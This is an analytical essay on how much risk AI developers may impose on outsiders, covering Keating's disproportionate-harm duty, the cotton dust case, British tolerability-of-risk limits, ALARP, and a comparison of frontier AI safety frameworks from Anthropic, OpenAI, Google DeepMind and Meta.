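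A critic of the release could do the reverse and define the group as the people who will die from it. Every dangerous activity disproportionately harms the people it kills, so the duty would forbid all dangerous activities.

A shared exposure that someone can identify before the release is a better basis. The customers of one utility qualify because the same attack would reach them all and the developer can describe them without knowing who will die. Keating judges a practice from the position of a representative member of the class it disadvantages most. The Clean Air Act's rule about the most exposed person works similarly and prevents a polluter from hiding a serious local danger in a national average.

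A group should not have to prove injury before the duty protects it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, an increase that statisticians can detect, though nobody can tell which patients the chemical harmed. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which is indistinguishable from chance. If proof of injury were required, the people exposed to the third chemical would have no protection.

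Deaths from an AI-assisted attack could be just as hard to detect. If 200 of the 20,000 customers die in an ordinary year, 20 more deaths from contaminated water would raise the toll by 10%. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiological studies can reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more. Most of the harm from a release might therefore never appear in statistics that the developer would have to answer for.

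The developer should not be the only one to define the groups. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for ethically problematic combinations. In the example, the developer decides and benefits but bears none of the risk, while the customers only bear the risk. A regulator could define the groups before it knew which definition would favour release, or it could let the exposed communities challenge the developer's definition.

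### The cotton dust case

US law has imposed a duty of this kind on employers. The leading precedent is the Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the cotton dust case. Workers who breathed the dust in cotton mills developed byssinosis, or brown lung disease, which in its worst form is irreversible and severely disabling. At least 35,000 current and former workers, about one in twelve, had that form.

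In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn manufacturing, with looser limits in other parts of the industry. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million. The industry wanted a limit of 500 micrograms for yarn manufacturing. Under that limit, about 25% of workers would have had at least the mildest grade of byssinosis, the lung disease caused by the dust, compared with 13% under OSHA's limit. Textile companies argued that the law required a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and benefits.

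The Court disagreed by five votes to three. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required regulators to protect workers from material impairment of health "to the extent feasible", and the majority used dictionaries to define "feasible" as "capable of being done". In the majority's view, Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable. OSHA therefore did not have to show that its standard's benefits justified its costs. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over safety citations, acknowledged that the ruling went further and barred cost-benefit weighing, which the commission had previously required.

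A feasible standard did not have to eliminate the disease. OSHA rejected a union's request for a limit of 100 micrograms as beyond the industry's technological capabilities. The standard also had to be affordable for the industry as a whole, though not for every company, and OSHA expected some marginal employers to close. The year before, in a case about benzene, the Court had required OSHA to show that a risk was significant before regulating it, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk.

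A business cannot avoid a feasibility rule by showing that its competitors are no safer. Keating describes a case in which a federal court upheld a coke-oven emissions limit that the cleanest plant in operation met only a third of the time. Regulators may require what an industry could achieve with determined effort and reasonable time to develop the technology. An equivalent rule would require an AI developer to do more than copy the safeguards that other companies already use.

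The case has clear limits as a precedent for AI. The Court was interpreting one phrase in a law about toxic hazards at work, and it did not hold that cost-benefit analysis is generally unfair. Its reasoning also leaves the choice to legislators, who could require balancing in a different statute. Keating reads a later decision, *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), as requiring agencies to weigh costs whenever they consider regulating a harmful substance, unless a statute specifically says otherwise.

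Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom Keating quotes, also criticize feasibility, arguing that it reflects neither a duty-based morality nor any straightforward concern for welfare. Under a feasibility rule, people's protection depends partly on how much the industry can afford. Keating concedes part of this. The rule presumes that an activity is valuable if it flourishes in the market, but he points out that diamond mining flourished under apartheid because Black South Africans had so few other ways to earn a living.

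### Does the duty forbid everything?

The most serious objection is that almost every activity will eventually kill someone. Keating puts an American driver's risk of death at about 1 in 6,000 a year, or 1 in 75 over a lifetime, and most trips are for routine purposes such as shopping or work. If no number of small benefits can justify a death, it is hard to see how driving to a video shop could be permissible. A chatbot with 50 million users will probably also contribute to somebody's death, however carefully its developer designs it. A duty that ruled out both driving and releasing such a chatbot would not help anyone make decisions.

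One reply is to judge complaints before anyone knows the outcome. The technician is already under the equipment, whereas a pedestrian faces only a small chance that any particular driver will hit her, so her complaint against the driver is weaker and ordinary benefits may outweigh it. The water company's customers still have a strong complaint, because a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk is six times the risk of driving, and the safeguard would reduce it to less than a third of the driving risk. A drawback of this approach is that each person's complaint gets weaker as the risk is spread over more people, even if the same number die.

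Drivers can also point out that they impose similar risks on one another. Keating calls this a "community of risk", in which each person gains more from the freedom to act than they lose in safety. He extends the argument to petrol tankers, which most people will never drive. Even Manhattan residents who rarely use a car may be better off in an economy that relies on tankers.

That extension could excuse almost anything, because an AI developer might claim that the water company's customers will share in the general prosperity that AI brings. Keating sets two limits on such claims. The benefit should normally arrive within the lifetime of the people at risk, and there must be no alternative that would improve their prospects without imposing a greater hardship on another class. The safeguard is such an alternative, so a promise of future prosperity does not excuse the developer from installing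 it. The customers also impose no comparable risk on the model's users.

Keating's own answer relies mainly on feasibility and on the requirement that a risk be significant. People need safety to carry out their plans, but they also need the freedom to act, and eliminating every small risk would make action impossible. He therefore judges whole practices instead of single acts. Cancelling one trip to the shops barely affects a driver. But no ordinary trip is more urgent than the others, so a rule against one would forbid them all, which would seriously damage the driver's life. Keating adds up the losses within one person's life, which he considers legitimate, but refuses to add them across different people.

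Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, objected that Keating's arithmetic is poor. If preventing each risk justifies its burden, preventing all of them must justify the total burden. Keating's position holds only if losing a thousand trips is more than a thousand times as bad as losing one. That is plausible for driving, since a person who can never travel may lose their job and most of their social life. It is less plausible for AI safeguards that cost $6 each. If fifty services needed one, someone who used them all would pay $300 a year, which matters to a poor household but is much less serious than a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death.

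These replies stop the duty from forbidding everything, but they leave much to judgement. Keating denies that a number alone can show whether a risk is significant. A petrol fire is about as likely when a motorcycle crashes as when a family car does, yet he thinks the risk is more significant in the car, because its buyers expect greater safety and motorcyclists already face so many other dangers. A developer would struggle to turn that distinction into a release policy. Steigleder finds in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have produced little more than sketches of how to decide which risks are compatible with people's rights.

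### Extending the duty to AI developers

No author appears to have proposed a disproportionate-harm duty for AI developers in these terms. The version here extends tort law and moral theory to AI. The nearest proposals concern negligence and regulation. A commentary in Lawfare argues for negligence liability because it focuses on the people who build AI systems and the harms they impose on others. That argument leaves open how much care is reasonable, a question on which Hand's formula and Keating's theory differ.

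Juries may already be closer to Keating's view. He cites advice among US product liability lawyers that a manufacturer should almost never defend a dangerous design by saying a safer one would have cost too much. A company that does so will probably lose and may also have to pay punitive damages. An AI developer that told a jury it had rejected the safeguard because $300 million is more than $247 million would be making the same argument.

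Lawsuits alone are not enough, because compensation comes too late for people who have died. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* concludes that regulators must therefore control some risks directly. Ramakrishnan (2026) also calls for regulating the most advanced AI models before harm occurs, with government institutions or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Neither proposal by itself determines how much harm a group may bear.

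The comparison with cotton mills is imperfect. Mill owners knew who their workers were, and the dust was certain to disable some of them. A developer may not know which utility is vulnerable, and the harm depends on criminals who might never attack. Keating built his argument around hazards that are sure to injure somebody, so it is weaker when there may be no victims. In another respect, the customers have a stronger claim than the mill workers did, because the workers at least earned wages from the activity that endangered them.

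A developer could also exploit the word "feasible" by describing its activity narrowly. It cannot monitor requests to weights that people have downloaded, so a feasibility rule might excuse it from the safeguard if its activity is described as publishing weights. If the activity is instead described as supplying people with a capable model, the developer can host the model, monitor it and still leave each user with $14 of the $20 benefit. OSHA judged feasibility by what the cotton industry as a whole could do, even though some companies would not survive. On that approach, a developer could not escape the safeguard by choosing a form of release that makes it impossible. Uses that need the weights themselves are harder to settle, such as analysing medical records that a hospital must keep on its own machines. Someone would have to decide whether losing such a use is comparable to leaving the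 water company's customers with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death.

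## The case for numerical limits on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a numerical limit on the risk anyone may have to bear for other people's benefit. An operator may not go ahead if the risk exceeds that limit, however valuable its product. If the risk is lower, the decision depends on costs and benefits, although the regulator gives extra weight to safety. Some researchers want AI developers to work under similar limits.

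### Three zones of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from such plants people should tolerate. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which describes three zones of risk. Regulators refuse a risk that is too great and ask for no further precautions against one that is small enough. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

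HSE calls risks in the middle zone "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk because it brings some benefit and they trust somebody to control it and keep reducing it, whereas they are content to leave an acceptable risk as it is.

Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. The Health and Safety Executive's comparisons with familiar dangers help show how large these risks are.

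| Yearly chance of death | Familiar danger with about that risk | Zone, if a nuclear plant imposed it on the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | The riskiest jobs in industries such as mining | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Upper limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest industries | Tolerable if ALARP |
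| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gas fires and explosions at home | Lower limit |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Lightning | Broadly acceptable |

The argument for the upper limit resembles the one for a disproportionate-harm duty. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live near it while people further away share the benefits. HSE observes that people expect risks they do not choose, such as this one, to be far smaller than the risks they take for themselves. The upper limit is lenient by that standard, because it lets an operator impose about as much danger on its neighbours as they already face from traffic.

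The lower limit is harder to justify by comparison with daily life. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the proposals of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr recommended the same upper limit of 1 in 10,000, because people accept about that much risk in everyday life. His lower target was 1 in 100 million, a hundred times stricter than Britain's lower limit.

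HSE extended the three zones beyond nuclear power in 2001. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the people HSE consulted accepted the framework as universally applicable. They were presumably thinking of factories and railways, not software that others can put to new uses.

Some limits apply to equipment instead of people. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, so a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would average at most one such failure a century. A limit on failures gives engineers a design target, but it does not measure any one passenger's risk, which depends on how often she flies.

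### When a safeguard costs too much

In the middle zone, an operator may omit a safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The test comes from a 1949 British case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal said that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases.

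The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula, but its principles for cost-benefit analysis give rules of thumb. An operator should be ready to spend up to twice the value of the harm prevented when the risk to the public is low, and ten times when it is high. For risks to workers, the factor is up to three.

HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards, explains why the factor varies. The factor should never be below 1, because that would imply a bias against safety, and it should rise as the risk approaches the upper limit. Beyond the limit, the operator must act almost regardless of cost. Inspectors could also raise the factor if a hospital or many children were nearby, because patients and children are more vulnerable and harder to evacuate.

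*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" as mainly qualitative. An operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. Normally it can answer by showing that it follows good practice from similar plants. ONR says this helps less in novel situations, where good practice is only a starting point. An AI developer would therefore have to argue its case in more detail than the operator of a familiar reactor.

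ONR also disregards whether an operator can afford a safeguard, so an operator whose business cannot survive the cost of a reasonable one has to close. ALARP differs in this respect from Keating's feasibility rule, which excuses an industry from precautions that threaten its long-run survival.

### The water company under a limit

Under the British nuclear limits, the developer in the invented example could not release the model without the safeguard, because each customer's risk of death would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper limit. The $1 billion benefit to users would not change this, and neither would an offer to pay each customer $13,000.

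With the safeguard, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000, which is half the upper limit but 50 times the lower one. The release is now in the middle zone, where the developer has to consider costs. The safeguard costs $300 million, about 1.2 times the $247 million loss it prevents. That is well below even the factor of 2 that HSE uses for low risks, so ALARP would require the developer to give customers the safeguard even if the upper limit did not.

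The table adds the two other precautions from earlier sections, a simple filter that halves the risk and a second safeguard that prevents the last expected death.

| Option | Customer's yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | Forbidden |
| Filter only ($50 million) | 1 in 2,000 | Forbidden, at five times the upper limit |
| Safeguard ($300 million) | 1 in 20,000 | Permitted |
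| Safeguard and second safeguard ($900 million) | Close to zero | Permitted, but the second safeguard is not required |

A developer who only weighed costs against benefits would install just the filter, but the upper limit rules out that choice. The second safeguard, which a feasibility rule might require, would cost about 46 times the value of preventing the death. That is grossly disproportionate even if costs can be up to 10 times the benefit, so the developer may release the model without it.

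The upper limit can be very expensive to meet when few people are at risk. If the utility served 20 customers instead of 20,000, the safeguard would prevent about one death every 53 years, at a cost of nearly $16 billion per death prevented, and the limit would still forbid release without it. The developer could pay for the utility's security staff instead, which would probably be much cheaper, but only if it knew which utility was vulnerable.

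If no safeguard existed, the limit would also forbid the release of a model that saved 77 patients a year and killed 20 customers. This is the most serious objection from those who favor cost-benefit balancing, and supporters of fixed limits must accept this result or allow exceptions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation allows the risk at a nuclear site to rise temporarily for essential work, such as decommissioning, if the operator monitors and controls it. A regulator could similarly permit a release to hospitals for a limited period, but after one exception for a valuable use, other developers will ask for the same treatment.

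### Limits on accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk applies equally whether customers die one at a time or all at once. Regulators address mass deaths by limiting societal risk, usually with a frequency-number (F-N) curve. For each number of deaths, N, the curve shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the operator's curve has to stay below it everywhere.

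The slope of the limit determines how much stricter the regulator is about larger accidents. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which a slope of −1 means that an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a tenth as often:

F = k ÷ N

Here k is a constant that sets the limit's overall strictness. The withdrawn chemical guidance assumed this slope. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a hundredth as often. The yearly probability may be at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

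A steeper slope gives a death more weight when it happens alongside many others, which conflicts with the balancer's claim that every death should count the same. In its chemical guidance, Britain's HSE said that researchers had questioned this extra aversion to large accidents, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. It also said that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

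The choice of limit matters even more than the slope. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treat a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss limit is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but a regulator looking for a societal limit to copy for AI would find little agreement among existing ones.

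In the example, even the British limit could change whether the developer may release the model. With a slope of −1, it would allow an accident that kills 20,000 people a yearly probability of at most 1 in 200,000. If a single disaster would kill all the water company's customers, its yearly probability with the safeguard is 1 in 20,000, ten times the limit. The developer would need a safeguard that removed 99.5% of the original risk instead of 95%. If the customers would die in separate incidents, the societal limit does not apply, and the developer may release the model with the original safeguard.

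### The proposal for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic proposal to apply such limits to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They think a developer should use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would be too great without safeguards.

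Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals try to poison a town's water once every ten years, and a successful attack kills 1% of the customers. If attacks succeed with probability p, each customer's yearly risk is 0.1 × p × 0.01, which stays below a limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as p is below 10%. The developer would therefore need safeguards for any model that raised the criminals' chance of success above 10%, and it could test for that ability with volunteers.

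Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly concern harm to outsiders. A limit on computing power or on a particular skill may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Risk thresholds also allow a developer to treat different dangers consistently. A developer that measures the risks of both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a greater danger from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would achieve this without any threshold.

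A risk threshold commits a developer to act on its risk estimate. Without one, a company could commission a careful study, learn that its model would probably cause 20 deaths a year, and release it anyway. A company that has already spent heavily on training has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and publishing a limit beforehand makes that harder. A threshold also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards, so a regulator does not have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date. The regulator does need enough expertise to check the developer's estimates.

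The paper's most serious objection to its own proposal is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. It also acknowledges that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Fixing the limit in advance therefore does not eliminate motivated reasoning, which can still bias the estimate. If the true risk is 1 in 9,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, a few optimistic assumptions are enough to secure a release. The paper suggests using outside assessors and dividing the problem among them. For a biological weapon, different people could separately estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it, so no single assessor would control the final figure.

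Another objection is that developers of general-purpose models, like electricity suppliers, cannot foresee every use of their product and are not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that the regulator should specify which harms count. They think limits are most justified where a single event could cause great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. The water attack fits this description because the criminals use the developer's model directly.

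The remaining objection is that people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on the value of a life and on what we owe to future generations. Advocates of numerical limits reply that companies already make this decision, without saying so, whenever they release a model. This is a good reason to discuss the limit openly, but it does not show that people could agree on a number.

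Whoever sets a numerical limit must first decide what it covers. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The same issue arises with successive AI models. If three models each added a 1-in-20,000 risk for the same customers, each release would be within the upper limit, but the customers' combined risk would be about 1 in 6,700, well above it. The limit must also cover a suitable period. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's planning, but could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

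Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in setting the limit. Greater benefits and more expensive safeguards are both reasons to allow more risk, although a regulator can leave the cost of safeguards to the ALARP principle (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable"). Because the risk is uncertain, the regulator must also choose whether to risk blocking safe models or releasing dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible.

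They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, because current risk estimates are weak. If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to pay for more tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

### Proposals and expert opinion since 2024

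Koessler and colleagues did not propose figures, and later work has developed the method more than the numbers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a risk management framework in 2025 in which a developer sets a tolerable level of risk and translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. One indicator measures the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the other shows how strong the safeguards must be once the score reaches a certain level.

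*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes the thresholds that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have recommended for eight categories of risk. The categories include weapons and cyberattacks, but also persuasion, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, for which deaths per year would not be a sensible measure. The researchers want wide margins of safety and a role for governments, academics and civil society in setting the thresholds. They define an intolerable-risk threshold as a measurable point at which a dangerous scenario becomes possible. This is easier to apply than a limit on probability, but it is open to Koessler and colleagues' objection that a possible harm may still be very unlikely.

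Khlaaf and Myers West think society has already set suitable limits for some uses of AI. They argue that models in military and safety-critical systems must meet the established standards for those systems, and that developers have no right to set weaker ones. This is persuasive for a model that helps control a reactor, but it does not settle the water company's case, in which the model is a criminal's tool rather than part of the plant.

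Schuett and colleagues asked specialists about risk thresholds in their 2024 survey. The table shows average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk needs no further safeguards | 0.91 |
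| Between those levels, developers should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should help to justify the thresholds | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk thresholds should not work as a strict rule, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

The specialists liked the three zones but agreed much less on how to use them. They were evenly divided on whether exceeding a limit should automatically prevent a release, the feature that most clearly distinguishes a limit from balancing. Participants from private companies were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on risk, with an average of −0.08 compared with 0.70. Many participants doubted that limits from other industries would suit AI (0.82), but on average they mildly supported using those limits as a guide (0.61).

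### Whether a limit is just balancing done earlier

Regulators often weigh benefits when they set a limit. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated aviation's benefit per death caused, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think that anyone defining a threshold should always consider benefits, even if the people who later apply it should not. A critic could reasonably say that a regulator who sets a limit this way has only done the balancing in advance.

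In the middle zone, the critic is largely right. *ALARP*, a paper on what the principle requires, starts from an apparent conflict between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which calls for a safety measure only if it costs no more than the benefits, and some regulators, who require measures that cost substantially more. But a balancer can get the same result by giving extra weight to the losses of the people at risk. Below the lower limit, balancing can even be stricter. If all 20,000 customers faced a 1-in-2-million risk, a $10,000 precaution that removed it would prevent an expected loss of $130,000. Balancing would require the precaution, but a regulator using the three zones would generally leave it to the developer.

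A fixed upper limit, such as the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, protects the customers to the same degree however many other people want to use the model. A limit based only on this release's benefits would rise with the number of users, so it would protect the customers no more than balancing does. It would allow up to 77 expected deaths a year, the number that a balancer treats as equal to the users' gain. Each of the 20,000 customers could then face a risk of 1 in 260 a year, about 38 times the British limit. If the model had ten times as many users, the permitted risk would rise to 1 in 26.

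A fixed limit can lose its advantage in practice if the company still decides whether its users' gains justify the danger to the customers. Under Koessler and colleagues' advice, a company might learn that its capability threshold allows too much risk but keep it because the model's abilities are so valuable. That may be sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it leaves the decision with the company unless the board or a regulator uses a veto.

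## How developers decide now

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test a model for and what they will do if they find one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the features these frameworks tend to share. One is a commitment to stop developing a model if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards.

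Under most frameworks, the company first uses a capability threshold to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Once those are in place, senior staff judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Companies describe their capability thresholds in detail but say much less about how much remaining risk they will accept.

### Anthropic's first policy and its replacement

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to adopting a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such capable models would need.

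A commitment of this kind did not depend on the model's benefits. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to provide them, however useful the model was without them. If the policy had covered the ability to attack a water company's control software, Anthropic would have had to install the $300 million safeguard in the invented example, even though cost-benefit balancing would not justify it.

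Anthropic thinks the policy changed its behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports in the post announcing version 3 of the policy that having to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous content. It began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy.

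But a company that writes its own commitments can revise them. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as minor in the policy's revision history.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic's basic rule is now to weigh benefits against costs and aim for the benefits to be greater. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and will grade its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

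Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards it uses, and assesses the overall risk. Outside experts will review some of these reports. Each report must address any gap between Anthropic's own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, but a gap does not automatically stop a release. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

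### Anthropic's reasons, and a reply

Anthropic's first reason for the change is that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

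Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerously capable. It says that policymakers have instead prioritized competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety has made little progress at the US federal level.

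Finally, a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. RAND's strictest standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the states with the best hackers. RAND describes meeting that standard as "currently not possible" and says doing so will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

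The news site Transformer headlined its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics can reply to Anthropic that a promise made in advance is meant to bind the company when keeping it becomes difficult. They can also question Anthropic's first reason. By its own account, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so uncertainty did not stop it from following its own rule, although it did make it harder to persuade other companies and governments.

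A more serious problem is that a rule requiring security nobody can provide amounts to a ban, which a company under commercial pressure may well break or reinterpret. A critic could answer that a ban is right if a model is too dangerous to keep without that security. Anthropic's argument against stopping on its own depends largely on what its competitors would do in the meantime.

Replacing fixed rules with balancing also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitments. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It could identify them only because its policy set a deadline and described how to test, which a promise that benefits will outweigh harms does not do.

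Anthropic's policy still includes thresholds. In April 2026, the company clarified that its threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The April revision also states that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Outsiders cannot hold the company to such a pause, because it has not committed to one.

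### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making a biological threat without human help |
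| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

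OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates High until the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need when it wrote the framework in April 2025, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them.

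A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's test for release is a risk threshold without a number. OpenAI says repeatedly that it wants people to enjoy the benefits of its models, but it does not say that a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. The word "sufficiently" in the test still leaves room for balancing, because a manager judging whether safeguards are sufficient may partly consider how much less useful stricter ones would make the model.

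OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In the invented example, a single disaster that killed all 20,000 of the water company's customers would meet this definition, but twenty deaths a year in separate incidents would not. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below this level, but the customers could not rely on the promise in its framework to withhold a dangerous model if the deaths came in separate incidents.

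In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of the company's core security document, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, and its *Safety* news page lists no such document among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. It has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new legal requirements. That document also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

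### Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. A company governance body must approve it before general release. The third version added a level for harmful manipulation, in which somebody uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

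Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind uses a capability threshold to trigger safeguards and then judges the risk. Asking staff for a safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, but it does not specify how strong the proof must be. People inside the company still decide whether to accept it.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts by listing the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, which involve cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta then describes scenarios that could lead to each outcome and tests whether releasing a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. If so, Meta rates the model's risk as High and may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate, meaning the model could no longer contribute substantially.

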